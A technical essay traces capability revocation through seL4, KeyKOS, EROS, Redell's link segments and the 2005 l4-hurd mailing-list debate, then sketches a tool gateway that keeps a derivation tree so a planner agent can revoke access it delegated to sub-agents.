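Average timings don't show how long the kernel might keep an urgent interrupt waiting. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with a static analysis of seL4, which derives an upper limit on running time from the code instead of from timed test runs. This kind of analysis can give a limit for the time until the next preemption point, but it can't give one limit for every revocation, because the total time depends on how many capabilities programs have derived.

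Checking for interrupts only at chosen points makes the kernel slightly slower to respond to them. In *To Preempt or Not To Preempt, That Is the Question*, Blackham, Tang and Heiser (2012) found that such a kernel can respond to interrupts in no more than twice the time taken by a kernel that can be interrupted at arbitrary points.

### What the proofs establish

According to Boyton, the data structures for copying, revoking and deleting are the most complex part of seL4. The kernel's main proof also covers them. It shows that the C code does only what the formal specification allows.

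The specification contains an explicit tree, in which each slot links directly to its parent's slot, while the C code has only the list and the test. The proof requires that the specification and the code always give each capability the same descendants. In the specification, Revoke continues until the starting capability has no descendants or is itself gone. So if Revoke finishes normally and the starting capability still exists, every capability that the tree recorded below it is gone. The proof doesn't cover copies that the tree records elsewhere, such as the tester's copy when the coder calls Revoke.

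In the security proofs, Boyton's model shows that if two groups of programs have no connection through which capabilities could pass, no sequence of operations can create one. The model omits the derivation tree and treats Revoke as repeatedly removing capabilities from some set, without specifying which ones. This is enough for the theorem, because removing capabilities can never connect two groups. But the theorem would hold even if Revoke deleted the wrong capabilities, so any assurance that it deletes the right ones has to come from the main proof.

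The proofs also apply only to particular configurations of the kernel. Grosvenor and Walker state that correctness proofs exist for several processor architectures and platforms. For 32-bit Arm, these proofs can also cover the virtual-machine extensions, and further proofs cover integrity and confidentiality, meaning that programs can't change or learn information without the authority to do so. A kernel built for a configuration without a proof may use the same list and loop, but they haven't been proved to work correctly there.

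## How did KeyKOS and EROS withdraw access without a tree?

KeyKOS and EROS let programs copy capabilities freely, and their kernels don't record which copy came from which. A program that may need to withdraw access later gives the recipient a capability to an intermediary, called a *forwarder*, which passes messages on to the real capability. The program withdraws access by destroying the forwarder.

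KeyKOS calls its capabilities *keys*. Hardy explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) that a message can carry four keys as well as data, and that the system copies them from sender to receiver. The receiver's key gives the same authority as the sender's, and the kernel marks neither as the original.

With a forwarder, the planner can cut off the coder without removing anything from the coder's slots. Some analysts thought they had proved that capability systems could not enforce revocation. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that these proofs considered only which capabilities each program holds and left out what the objects between a program and its target might do.

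### Redell's link segments

The idea is older than KeyKOS. Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, describes several ways for one program, A, to give another, B, access to an object and later take it back.

A could put a caretaker program in front of the object, but then every access would require a call to that program. If A controlled B's memory, it could search there for the capability and weaken it. A would have to stop B first, since B could keep moving the capability around, and would still miss any copies B had given away. The system could also let an object's owner revoke access. But B would then need to be an owner too in order to revoke a copy it had passed on, and could interfere with everyone else's access.

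Redell's alternative was for A to store its capability in a small piece of memory, called a *link segment*, and give B an "indirect" capability to that segment. When B uses the indirect capability, the kernel follows it to the stored one, which B can never read. B can do the same for a third program by putting its indirect capability in a new link segment, which creates a chain. The kernel allows only the rights that appear at every step of the chain, so each giver can reduce or withdraw the access that passes through its own link segment.

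In this design, a program could send the kernel into an endless loop by storing an indirect capability in the same link segment that the capability pointed to. Redell considered limiting the length of chains but found that inelegant. The system would also fill up with tiny segments, and the kernel would have to follow the whole chain every time a program used an indirect capability.

The thesis therefore proposes a version built into the kernel, with two ways to pass on a capability. *Copy* makes a capability equal to the existing one, and *son* makes one below it, much like the *imitate* and *mint* operations that Elkaduwe later gave the seL4 prototype. Each son gets an entry in a system-wide table, and the entry points up to its parent's. To revoke some rights, the kernel clears them in one entry. Every capability further down loses them too, because the kernel follows the entries up through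 that one whenever the capability is used. Redell's capabilities do form a tree, but the kernel only follows it upwards and never has to find a capability's descendants.

Redell accepted one objection to this scheme, that the giver must decide early which capabilities it may later want to revoke. The same objection applies to forwarders. In the thesis, he recommends passing a revocable capability whenever there is any doubt about the recipient.

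### The intermediaries in KeyKOS and its successors

In *Security in KeyKOS*, Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues describe two ways to end access to an object. One is to destroy the object, and the other, "less drastic and only slightly more expensive", is to put an intermediate object in the path and destroy the intermediate object instead. An ordinary KeyKOS *domain*, roughly a process, can be the intermediate object, because the holder of a key usually can't tell whether the key leads directly to its target.

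For memory, the intermediary can be a *node*, a kernel object with 16 slots for keys. Programs build address spaces out of nodes, and Hardy notes that a change to a node takes effect immediately in every address space that includes it. The planner could put the key to a page in a node and let the coder use the node as memory but not read the keys inside. The planner could then empty the slot, which would remove the page from the coder's address space and from any other that used that node.

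EROS moved the message forwarder into the kernel and called it a *wrapper*. CapROS, which continued EROS, presumably inherited the wrapper, since the CapROS project (2009) refers readers to a description of EROS and calls the two architectures mostly similar. In 2005, Shapiro planned to simplify the mechanism for Coyotos, the next design after EROS, and probably to replace it with one based on endpoints.

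| System | Intermediary | How the giver ends access |
|---|---|---|
| Redell's first design | link segment | destroys the segment, or weakens the capability in it |
| Redell's second design | "revoker", an entry in a kernel table | clears rights in the entry |
| KeyKOS | intermediate object, such as a domain or a node | destroys it, or empties the node's slot |
| EROS | wrapper, a kernel object | destroys it |

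### One message through a wrapper

The fullest account of the wrapper is a mailing-list post by Shapiro (2005), *Wrapper design patterns*. A wrapper is a node that the kernel treats in a special way, and five of its fields matter:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| CF | the real capability, to which the kernel forwards messages |
| DF | one word of data |
| Control field | bits that tell the kernel what to replace in each message, including W (a data word) and C (a capability) |
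| SDF | spare field for the data word that the kernel replaced |
| SCF | spare field for the capability that the kernel replaced |

Suppose the gateway is a process on EROS and keeps a record of what the planner may do. It creates a wrapper, puts a capability to itself in CF and the address of the planner's record in DF, sets W, and gives the planner a capability to the wrapper. A request to read a file then goes through these steps:

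1. The planner sends the request to its wrapper capability.
2. Because W is set, the kernel saves the first data word of the message in SDF and puts the value of DF in its place.
3. If C is also set, the kernel saves and replaces the first capability in the message. Servers mostly use this to get back a more powerful capability to the wrapper itself.
4. The kernel delivers the message to the gateway, which CF designates.
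5. The gateway uses the first word to find the planner's record, checks the request against it and replies. The reply goes straight to the planner, through a single-use capability that the kernel created when the planner made the call.

The data word does the same job as a badge in seL4, since the planner cannot choose or change it. The planner also cannot read any of the wrapper's fields, so it cannot extract the real capability and bypass the wrapper.

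The kernel doesn't interpret the gateway's rules. In the slides *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004), Shapiro points out that the EROS kernel cannot determine when an object implemented by a program is read-only. As on seL4, the gateway has to enforce such limits itself, and agents with different limits need wrappers with different data words.

Whoever creates a wrapper can also change what it points to, as Shapiro (2005) explains in *Re: Revocation vs destruction*, so the planner could switch the coder to a weaker capability without sending it a new one. But the coder would have no guarantee that its access would last, which is one reason Shapiro wanted programs to be able to detect wrappers.

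### Why every copy stops working

EROS uses version numbers to destroy wrappers, as it does for any other object. Every object has an *allocation count*, and most kinds of capability store the count that the object had when the capability was made. To invalidate all capabilities to an object, the kernel adds one to the object's count. It then treats capabilities with the old count as void.

Suppose the coder's wrapper has a count of 41. The coder's capability contains the number 41, and so does every copy, including those the coder gives the tester and those the tester passes on. When the planner destroys the wrapper, the count becomes 42 and all of these capabilities are void. The kernel doesn't need to record how many there are or who holds them. If the kernel later reuses the node, the new capabilities will contain 42, so the old ones can't reach the new object.

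The single-use reply capabilities work in a similar way. They contain a *call count*, which changes with every call, so a program that has copied one can't use it to reply a second time. *Cancellation forwarding*, a GNU design note for the Hurd, another operating system, applies the same method to cancelling requests. Under this design, a client cancels a request by incrementing a number attached to its receive buffer, which invalidates the capability it had given the server.

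A count has a fixed number of bits, so it eventually wraps around to earlier values. A capability voided long ago could then match again and give its holder access to whatever now occupies the node. Eric Northup calculated how soon this could happen. These systems regularly save their whole state to disk in a checkpoint, and an object's count rises at most once per checkpoint. KeyKOS originally had 16-bit counts and a checkpoint every five minutes, so a count would take over seven months to wrap around. With 24 bits and a checkpoint every minute, it would take almost 32 years. The developers designed ways to recover used-up counts but never needed to build them.

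Redell had faced the same problem with identifiers that the system never reuses. In his thesis, he estimated that 48-bit identifiers would last about a century even if the system used a new one every 10 microseconds.

Memory needs additional bookkeeping because the processor looks up addresses in a page table and doesn't compare allocation counts. EROS builds page tables from nodes as programs need them, and it tracks which table entries depend on which node so that it can remove them when the node changes. The kernel therefore does keep a list for memory, but of page table entries rather than capability holders.

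### The planner, the coder and the tester with forwarders

With forwarders, the planner keeps its own capability to the repository and gives the coder one to a forwarder. The coder puts a second forwarder in front of the first and gives the tester a capability to that:

```
planner  ───────────────────────────────► repository
coder    ───────────────► forwarder 1 ──► repository
tester   ─► forwarder 2 ─► forwarder 1 ─► repository
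reviewer ───────────────────────────────► repository
```

This arrangement meets all three demands. If the planner destroys forwarder 1, the coder loses access, and so does the tester, because forwarder 2 now leads nowhere. The planner doesn't have to know that the tester exists. If the coder destroys forwarder 2, only the tester loses access. The reviewer keeps access in both cases because its capability doesn't pass through either forwarder.

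The coder can cut off the tester only because it created forwarder 2 before handing anything over. If the coder had sent the tester a plain copy of its own capability, both agents would hold capabilities to forwarder 1. The planner could still cut off both, but the coder couldn't cut off the tester. Creating forwarder 2 afterwards wouldn't help, because the tester's copy would still lead directly to forwarder 1. To cut off only the tester, the planner would have to give the coder access through a new forwarder and then destroy forwarder 1.

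With forwarders, any agent that plans ahead can revoke what it passed on. On seL4, planning ahead would not help the coder with most kinds of object.

The planner also has to decide how many forwarders to make. In Redell's example, a professor lets a class use a grading program. The professor doesn't need to revoke each student's access separately, so one revoker is enough for the whole class, as long as the students can't use it against one another. A planner could likewise give five coders one shared forwarder, but then it could only cut off all five together.

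A forwarder controls only what passes through it. Rajunas and colleagues warn that if two programs can exchange keys, destroying the intermediary may not sever the connection. For example, the coder might ask the repository for a capability to a single file. If the repository returns a direct capability, the coder can keep using it after the planner destroys forwarder 1.

To prevent this, the intermediary has to inspect messages and put a new forwarder in front of every capability they carry. Heiser's lecture notes on EROS (2002) describe a *reference monitor* that does this and can later revoke the forwarders if the security policy changes. Shapiro suggested using such a monitor to replace the wrapper whenever a capability passed from one user to another. When Pierre Thierry asked how the system would detect this, Shapiro answered in *Re: Wrapper design patterns* (2005) that in this scenario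 the only paths between users go through the monitor. A tool gateway is in a similar position for tool calls, but it can't intercept a handle that one agent sends another by some other route.

### Limits on nesting and the cost of a chain

The two-forwarder arrangement requires one forwarder to lead to another. KeyKOS domains can do this, since one domain can send a message to the next. Earlier versions of EROS allowed wrappers to be nested up to a fixed depth, but the version that Shapiro described in 2005 allowed no nesting, so the coder could not have put a wrapper around its own wrapper capability.

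The coder could instead run an ordinary process that forwards the tester's messages. Or it could ask the planner to create a second wrapper that leads directly to the repository. The planner would then, in effect, have to keep a derivation record by hand, noting that the tester's wrapper belonged with the coder's so that it could destroy both when it wanted to cut off the coder.

Nesting wrappers would not solve the attenuation problem either. If each wrapper in a chain replaces the first data word, the gateway receives only the word from the last wrapper, the one it made for the planner. Requests from the planner, the coder and the tester would all arrive with the planner's word, just as they would all carry the planner's badge on seL4. Redell's chains avoid this because the kernel combines the rights at every step, but that works only for rights the kernel can interpret.

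Each forwarder in a chain also slows every call. Rajunas and colleagues put a message from one KeyKOS domain to another at about 200 System/370 instructions, and a domain that acts as a forwarder adds at least one message. It can pass on the caller's reply key with the request, so that the answer goes straight back to the caller. With one message each, three forwarders would add about 600 instructions per call, plus whatever their own programs do.

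A wrapper should add less overhead because the kernel does the forwarding without running another program, but Heiser noted in 2002 that there was no data on the overhead of indirection in EROS. Redell expected chains to be too slow for memory, which programs use constantly, and proposed that the hardware cache the destinations of recently used chains. This would have made entries in the hardware's lookup table 50% larger.

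seL4 does the extra work when capabilities are copied and revoked, not when they are used. With forwarders, revoking takes one step regardless of the number of copies, but every call from an agent at the end of a long chain takes extra work.

### Space banks

KeyKOS and EROS do have one recursive operation, but it applies to storage. Programs get their pages and nodes from a *space bank*. Hardy describes how a program gets a node from a bank and can later return it, which voids every key to that node. A program can also order the bank to reclaim everything ever obtained from it.

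A bank can have inferior banks with their own storage limits, and those can have inferior banks of their own. In *Questions about KeyKOS*, a thread Schnabel began in 2019, the KeyKOS developer Bill Frantz explains that a program might hold a bank only to make inferior banks for other programs. The Prime Space Bank is at the top and controls the storage that all the others draw from.

Suppose the planner creates a bank for the coder, and the coder creates a sub-bank for the tester. If the planner destroys the coder's bank, it reclaims all storage allocated from both banks. This also destroys the coder and the tester, because processes are made of nodes, which are part of that storage. The effect is much like revoking untyped memory in seL4. EROS also has a gentler option that transfers the destroyed bank's storage to the parent bank.

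Although the EROS kernel keeps no tree of capabilities, the bank program maintains a hierarchy of banks. According to Shapiro, a single process implements all of them. A capability to a bank is a wrapper around a capability to that process, and the wrapper's data word points to the process's record of the bank. With each request, the process also receives a more powerful capability to the wrapper, which lets it destroy one bank without affecting the rest.

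Destroying a bank does not revoke access to objects whose storage came from elsewhere. If the coder has sent a copy of its repository capability to an agent outside the planner's banks, that copy still works, because the repository and the slot that holds the copy both still exist. To disable the copy, the planner has to destroy the object it leads to, which could be a forwarder.

Wrappers are nodes, however, and nodes come from banks, so the planner could use banks to get around the ban on nesting. It would create one bank for the coder's access and a second bank below it for the tester's, then make a wrapper from each. Both wrappers would lead directly to the repository. If the planner gave the coder control of the lower bank, the coder could destroy that bank to cut off the tester, and the planner could destroy the upper bank to cut off both. But the coder would need the planner's help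 every time it wanted to share its access, because only the planner holds the unwrapped capability.

### How often programs used selective revocation

In *Wrapper design patterns*, Shapiro listed the ways EROS programs had used wrappers and reported that selective revocation was "a VERY rare operation". Apart from wrappers for handling memory faults, which are unrelated to revocation, the list had only two entries. Shapiro said the post was late because it was hard to believe the list was so short.

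Wrappers were most commonly used as in the space bank, where one server implements many objects and must be able to destroy each separately. Each object needs at least one wrapper. An EROS node holds 32 capabilities, but a wrapper uses only a few of its fields, so most of the node is wasted.

The other was a security monitor in KeyNIX, a version of Unix that ran on KeyKOS. The monitor held the real capability and copied messages across. It let a program send messages to one with a higher security classification but blocked the replies, so that no secrets could reach the lower level. It was meant to control the flow of information, and revocation was at most a side effect.

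Shapiro, a developer who knew the systems well, wrote the list from memory and did not count cases. The sample of programs was also small. In the 2019 thread, Shapiro wrote that KeyKOS, EROS and Coyotos had never had enough user-level applications for a sensible comparison with other systems.

In the space bank, the same server creates and destroys a wrapper, and it destroys the wrapper because the object is gone, not because it has stopped trusting the holder. A planner that cuts off a misbehaving coder is closer to a user revoking a capability passed to another user, which Shapiro mentioned only as something wrappers could do "in principle".

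## Should every handover be revocable by default?

A debate on the l4-hurd mailing list in October 2005 centred on Shapiro's view that programs rarely need selective revocation. Marcus Brinkmann, Matthieu Lemerre and other developers wanted to rebuild the Hurd on L4. L4sec, a planned version of L4 with capabilities, was designed to let a sender take back anything it had passed on. Shapiro thought a sender should normally give up that power.

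In L4sec, a process passes on a capability with *map*, which gives the recipient a *revocable copy*, subordinate to the sender's own capability. The sender can withdraw the copy with *unmap*, along with everything the recipient has mapped from it. In EROS, the recipient gets a *plain copy*, equal to the sender's own capability, unless the sender uses a forwarder.

### Shapiro's comparison

According to *Summary comparison table* (Shapiro, 2005), the kernel directly provides revocable copies in L4 and plain copies in EROS. Programs on either system have to build the other operation themselves, which takes extra messages.

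Both operations use up kernel memory in L4, but neither does in EROS, because a plain copy there needs no new storage and the program that creates a forwarder supplies the storage for it.

The designs also differ in whether a process can delegate the right to revoke. An EROS program holds a separate capability to the forwarder's storage and can pass it to another program, which can then destroy the forwarder. Shapiro's table has "no" for L4, but Brinkmann (2005), in *Revocation vs destruction*, found a way to do it. A process that can copy its own capability could map the recipient's capability from that copy, then give the copy away with *grant*, an L4 operation that moves a capability. The process that receives the copy can then revoke the recipient's capability. Shapiro replied that this transfers the right to revoke but doesn't let two processes share it. To allow sharing, L4 would need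 a capability for the kernel's record of the mapping.

A revocable copy in L4 disappears when the sender exits, but in EROS it can survive because it depends on the space bank that supplied the forwarder's storage rather than on the sending process.

Some of these differences would have been easy to remove. L4 developer Skoglund (2005) said that adding plain copies to L4 would take a few lines of code. Bernhard Kauer, who worked on L4sec, estimated about 30 lines but believed that systems could manage without plain copies.

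### How often does a sender need to revoke?

Shapiro argued that the kernel should provide the operation that programs use most. In his experience with KeyKOS and EROS, Shapiro wrote, three kinds of transfer made up the overwhelming majority:

- A server gives a new object to the only client that will use it.
- Two programs that trust each other share a capability.
- A client lends a capability to a server that it trusts to handle it correctly.

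In all three cases, a plain copy is enough.

Lemerre replied that clients in the Hurd often don't fully trust their servers. For example, a client might let a server write to a file and later want to end that access so the server can't keep using the file as free storage. Brinkmann objected that a server can destroy an object it wants back, but Lemerre explained that in this example the client is the one revoking, and the file system that implements the file isn't involved. Shapiro answered that reclaiming storage has nothing to do with revocable copies. That is true, but it doesn't help a client that wants to keep the file and end the server's access, so Lemerre's example holds.

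Lemerre also described a client that lets only one server send it messages at a time, by revoking the capability from one server before giving it to another. Shapiro suspected a mistake in how the design queued messages, but acknowledged that there was an issue.

Nobody in the debate had measured how often the Hurd would need each kind of copy. Shapiro expected revocable copies to become more common as servers grew larger and trust between programs became less equal, though he still thought plain copies would be more frequent. Marcus Brinkmann (2005) thought revocable copies would probably be enough for many transfers from clients to servers, but that starting a new process required many plain ones. The frequency argument therefore depends on how much the programs in a system trust one another.

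### Depending on everyone in between

A recipient in L4sec can rely on its capability only if no process that passed it along revokes it maliciously or exits too early. Shapiro (2005) modelled a revocable copy as two capabilities, one for using the object and one for revoking that use. Each further revocable copy in a chain adds another revoking capability. To predict whether its next call will work, the recipient would have to know who holds each of these, and no ordinary process can find that out.

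Plain copies solve only part of this problem. If the planner gives the coder a revocable capability and the coder gives the tester a plain copy of it, the planner can still revoke the tester's copy, but the coder can't. Skoglund pointed out that a cautious recipient must therefore trust everyone who can revoke the capability that was copied, and Shapiro agreed. Lemerre added that under either design, someone could destroy the object itself during an operation. Shapiro conceded that plain copies alone don't prevent this.

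Lemerre and Shapiro also disagreed about how much harm a revocation does. Lemerre thought that a client that lost its capability to a service only had to be ready for an error on its next call. Shapiro at first complained that this would add error checks to millions of simple interactions, but later accepted that such an error is exactly as hard to handle as any other.

Losing memory is worse, because a program can lose a page halfway through changing its data. L4 also used unmap to reclaim memory for other purposes, and a recipient might not know how to get its page back. Skoglund answered that every program could include a pager, a component that restores lost memory. Shapiro thought applications shouldn't have to deal with this.

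### When the sender exits

When a process in L4sec exits, the system takes back its address space, which revokes everything the process had passed on. To exit without breaking other programs, the process would have to wait until they had all reported that they were finished with its capabilities. A hostile recipient could keep it running forever by never sending that report.

Lemerre suggested that processes that only pass a capability along could use grant and then exit. Shapiro replied that this helps only if every process in the chain does so, which the recipient can't check. It would also mean that two processes could never hold the same capability at once. Shapiro thought the decision about whether several parties can share a capability should be separate from the decision about who can revoke it. Grant would suit an agent that only passes the capability along, but not a planner that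 will keep using the repository.

A system can make every handover revocable without cutting off recipients when the sender exits. EROS forwarders can outlive the process that made them. In seL4, when a capability is deleted, the capabilities derived from it move up the derivation tree and keep working. The argument about exit is therefore an objection to how L4sec ends processes, not to revocable copies in general.

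### Restoring plain copies with a central server

The Hurd developers planned to recreate plain copies on L4 with a *capability server*. A recipient would exchange its revocable copy for one made from the server's own capability, so the original sender couldn't revoke it. This takes at least three messages per copy. The server also needs a copy of every capability in the system, so a program could exhaust the server's storage by creating objects. The exchange fails if the sender revokes the capability before the exchange is complete.

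Shapiro (2005) then found a more serious fault by tracing the steps. Call the planner's capability *R* and the revocable copy it gives the coder *R.1*:

| Step | With a true plain copy | With the capability server |
|---|---|---|
| Planner gives coder a revocable copy | coder has R.1 | coder has R.1 |
| Coder gives tester a plain copy | tester has R.1 | tester has R |
| Planner revokes R.1 | coder and tester lose access | only the coder loses access |

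The server has given the tester a way to escape the planner's revocation. Brinkmann noted that the coder could also escape it by exchanging its own copy.

To fix this, the server would have to put the tester's capability beside the coder's in the tree of revocable copies. Shapiro showed that any operation that can do this is a more general form of plain copying, so a kernel that provided such an operation wouldn't need the server.

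Brinkmann (2005) conceded the point. He had earlier proposed a bit that would let a sender forbid the exchange. This would stop the escape, but nobody could make a plain copy of a marked capability. Brinkmann concluded that such a server is adequate only for flat hierarchies, and that kernels should provide both operations.

Bas Wijnen, another participant, had suggested that each server could handle copying for its own objects through a library. Brinkmann objected that the server would then learn about every copy, and that a recipient would have to call a server it might not trust just to accept a capability. Every server would also have the central server's problems.

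This is the strongest of Shapiro's arguments. It shows that a system with chains of handovers needs plain copies as well as revocable ones, but it doesn't show which should be the default.

### Who may delete the record?

In *Why kernel REVOCABLE COPY is difficult*, Shapiro (2005) asked who should supply the storage for the record that a revocable copy needs. If the kernel supplies it, programs can make revocable copies until the storage runs out, and then even privileged programs can't make any more. Shapiro's rule was that whoever supplies storage must always be free to deallocate it. If doing so breaks an agreement, either the agreement is badly designed or the wrong party is supplying the storage.

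Shapiro considered three possible sources of storage for the capability server's records, and none was satisfactory. If the server provides the storage, one program can exhaust what everyone needs. If the creator of the object provides it, a hostile recipient can tie up the creator's storage. If each process that makes a copy provides the storage for its record, that process can also delete the record and so revoke the copy, and the recipient again depends on every process in between. Lemerre proposed that the server track how much storage each client uses and count it against that client. Shapiro thought this would work but would lead to a centralised, inflexible system.

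EROS didn't always follow the rule either. In *Approaches to storage allocation*, Shapiro (2005) explained that clients supply a space bank for their objects and can destroy it at any time. If a server links several clients' objects in one list, any client can remove part of the list by destroying its bank. Lemerre had raised the same problem. Shapiro knew of no good solution, so a few trusted servers, such as the window manager, kept these lists in storage that their clients didn't supply.

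Shared objects needed an exception too. For a shared code repository, Shapiro suggested a separate space bank that didn't belong to any particular user. Someone still had to control the bank, and the other users had to trust that person not to destroy it.

The rule therefore works well for private objects but less well for shared ones. It is hard to apply to a derivation record because each entry links to entries whose storage other parties may have supplied.

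### What seL4 changed

seL4 avoids most of this problem because whoever provides the recipient's slot also pays for the record, a possibility missing from Shapiro's three. Elkaduwe, Derrin and Elphinstone, in *Kernel Design for Isolation and Assurance of Physical Memory* (2008), explain that the kernel sets aside its own memory at boot and allocates none for bookkeeping afterwards. Deleting a record deletes only the capability in that slot and leaves the rest of the list intact.

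Shapiro had mentioned a similar arrangement for EROS, in which the recipient supplies in advance the storage for the forwarder that allows its access to be revoked.

The current kernel also supports both kinds of copy. For most objects, a copy of the original capability is revocable, while a copy of a derived capability is plain. Skoglund quoted Shapiro's requirements for a plain copy of a revocable copy. If the planner revokes the coder's capability, the tester's copy must disappear too, but if the coder only overwrites its own capability, the tester's copy must survive. Sibling capabilities in seL4 meet both requirements.

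seL4 is less flexible about delegating the right to revoke. A program can let another revoke from an original capability by giving it access to the CNode that holds it, but the other program can then copy the original and use it. Shapiro's model, with one capability for use and another for revocation, keeps these powers apart.

### Which premises hold for AI agents?

None of these messages discusses AI agents, so applying the arguments to them is an inference. On balance, it favours revocable handovers by default.

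The frequency argument applies poorly to AI sub-agents. The planner keeps using the repository after it gives the coder access, and it has reason to trust the coder less than itself, since the coder may misunderstand the task or follow malicious instructions in a file. This is closer to Lemerre's client lending a file than to any of Shapiro's three common transfers. Most sub-agents will probably finish without anyone revoking their access, but the planner can't tell in advance which ones will go wrong. Making a handover revocable unnecessarily means the gateway stores an extra record, but if the planner hands out a plain copy, it can't later revoke that copy alone.

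Dependence on intermediaries also matters less. The tester works for the coder, which can usually stop it anyway, and a revoked handle causes a failed tool call rather than missing memory. Dependence matters more when the recipient also works for someone else. If the planner gives a handle to another company's agent, that agent may have to deliver a result to its own customer, and it would need to know who could revoke its access.

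Sub-agents raise almost the same problem of exit, because they are short-lived. If the coder finishes while the tester is still running, a gateway that copied L4sec would end the tester's access. The gateway should therefore keep the coder's record after the coder ends, so that the tester can continue and the planner can still revoke the tester's access. Whether the tester should continue is a separate decision.

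The objection to a central server is much weaker here, because every tool call already goes through the gateway. But the gateway could have the same flaw as the capability server. If the tester asks for a new handle and the gateway makes one directly from its own capability to the repository, the planner's revocation won't remove that handle. The gateway has to record the new handle below or beside the one the tester already holds.

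A separate right to revoke would also be useful. The user could let a monitoring agent cut off the coder without giving the monitor access to the repository.

The who-pays rule fits a hierarchy of agents better than it fitted the Hurd. Agents don't supply the gateway's storage, so a coder stuck in a loop could fill it with new handles. To prevent this, the gateway could give the planner an allowance of records and let it pass part of that allowance to the coder, much as programs divide space banks. Each handle that the planner or the coder passed on would count against its own allowance, and it could delete that handle's record at any time. Shapiro considered it a defect that intermediaries who supplied the storage for records could also revoke, but here it gives the coder the power over the tester that the second demand requires.

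## How could a tool gateway keep a derivation tree?

A tool gateway could keep a derivation tree by recording, for every handle, the handle from which an agent derived it. The following design is a sketch that combines parts of seL4, KeyKOS and EROS, not a description of an existing product. Like seL4, it records every derivation, but without seL4's limit of one level. Like a chain of forwarders, it can make a handle depend on every handle between it and the repository.

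### The record for one handle

| Field | Contents | Example: the coder's handle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 128 random bits, so that nobody can guess it | C |
| Parent | the handle from which an agent derived this one | P, the planner's handle |
| Holder | the agent session that may use it | the coder's session |
| Tool | the tool or resource | the code repository |
| Restrictions | permitted operations and arguments | read everything, write to one branch |
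| Expiry | when the handle stops working | 15:00 today |
| State | live or revoked | live |

The gateway's own record for the repository is G, which has no parent. The planner's handle P and the reviewer's handle R are children of G. The coder's handle C is a child of P, and the tester's handle T is a child of C.

An *agent session* is one running agent, as represented in the gateway. The program that runs the agents gives each session its own secret and attaches that secret to the agent's requests, outside any text the model reads or writes. An identifier such as C can then be an ordinary string in the model's context, because an attacker who finds it in a log can't use it without the coder's secret.

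### Derive, call and revoke

The gateway needs three operations:

```
usable(handle, caller):
    handle is live, has not expired and belongs to caller,
    and nothing above it in the tree rules it out

derive(caller, parent, new_holder, restrictions, expiry):
    lock the parent's record
    if not usable(parent, caller): refuse
    if restrictions or expiry exceed the parent's: refuse
    save a new live record below parent, with a random identifier
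    unlock the parent's record and return the identifier

call(caller, handle, operation, arguments):
    if not usable(handle, caller): refuse
    if the restrictions forbid this operation or these arguments: refuse
    note that the call has started
    result = tool(operation, arguments, real credential)
    for each new access right in result:
        derive a child of handle and put its identifier in the result
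    note that the call has finished and return result

revoke(caller, target):
    if caller holds no live handle above target: refuse
    invalidate target and everything derived from it
    return a list of the calls still running under those handles
```

When the planner starts the coder, it calls `derive` with its own handle P, the coder's session and the limits it wants. The gateway returns the identifier C, which the planner puts in the message describing the task. Because C belongs to the coder's session, the planner can't make calls with it and can only name it to revoke it.

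In seL4, revoking a capability deletes everything derived from it but keeps the capability itself. In this design, revoke also removes the handle that the caller names, because the planner will usually want to cut off the coder as well as the agents below it.

### Three ways to invalidate a subtree

The pseudocode doesn't specify how `revoke` invalidates the descendants or how `usable` detects that they are invalid. The two kernels suggest different methods, and another is to use version numbers, as EROS does to void capabilities.

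seL4's answer is to find every descendant and invalidate each one. If the planner revokes C, the gateway marks C as revoked, looks up its children, finds T and marks that too. The tester's next call then needs only one lookup, because T's own record shows that it no longer works. If the coder revokes T, the gateway marks only T. The reviewer's handle isn't below either starting point, so nothing happens to it.

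RuVix, an operating-system kernel project with capability code inspired by seL4, implements this strategy in a few dozen lines. Each node stores its first child, its next sibling, its depth and whether it is still valid. The revoke function marks a node as invalid, calls itself on every child and returns the number of capabilities revoked. Unlike seL4, RuVix stores the tree explicitly and lets a capability have grandchildren. A similar function lists everything a revocation would remove, so a planner could check the consequences first.

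Like a chain of forwarders, the gateway could leave the descendants' records alone and check the whole path at each call. If the planner revokes C, the gateway changes only C's record. When the tester next makes a call, the gateway finds T live, follows the parent field to C, finds C revoked and refuses the call. If the coder revokes only T, the coder's own calls still pass, since the path from C through P to G is intact. Neither revocation affects the reviewer, whose path runs from R straight to G.

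This works better than nested EROS wrappers, which would make the tester's requests look like the planner's. The gateway receives the tester's own handle and looks up that handle's ancestors, so it can identify the caller and apply the limits of every handle on the path. The planner could also narrow the coder's rights later, which would narrow the tester's too.

Several designs for AI agents check the path in some form. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization layer for tool calls that walks each chain of delegated tokens from the last recipient back to the first token. It checks for revocation at every step without relying on stored results from earlier checks. However, it compares each token's limits with a snapshot of its parent's limits taken at delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stores delegations as relations in OpenFGA, an open-source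 authorization engine. To decide on a request, the engine follows these relations recursively and evaluates any conditions attached to them, such as an expiry time.

Version numbers take more care. Suppose each record has a version, and each child stores the version its parent had at the time of derivation. If P is at version 4 and C is at version 2, C's record stores a 4 and T's stores a 2. To withdraw everything it has handed out, the planner has the gateway raise P to version 5. The coder's next call fails because C's record still stores a 4.

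With nested handles, the gateway has to check every link in the path. In the tester's case, T contains a 2 and C is still at version 2, so a gateway that compared T only with its parent would allow the call and miss the mismatch between C and P further up. EROS needed only one comparison for each capability because every copy of a capability to a forwarder led to the same object. Nested forwarders also require a check at each link.

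| | Mark every descendant | Check every ancestor | Compare versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner cuts off coder and tester | mark C and T | mark C | raise P from 4 to 5 |
| Coder cuts off tester | mark T | mark T | raise C from 2 to 3 |
| Records read for the tester's call if nobody has revoked anything | T | T, C, P, G | T, C, P, G |
| Records read for the reviewer's call | R | R, G | R, G |

Raising a version removes every child at once, so a planner with two coders couldn't use it to cut off only one. The gateway still needs the live-or-revoked field for that. But versions let a planner withdraw everything it has passed on in one step and keep using its own handle. Any handle it derives afterwards contains the new version and works normally.

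Checking every ancestor looks like the best starting point for AI agents. Revoking a handle takes one change, however many handles descend from it, and also catches descendants the gateway learns about only after the revocation. The drawback is that each call requires extra reads, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that the resulting delay grows with the depth of the delegation tree. But agent trees are usually shallow. Claude Code, for example, allows three layers of sub-agents by default. A call to a remote tool also takes much longer than reading a handful of records.

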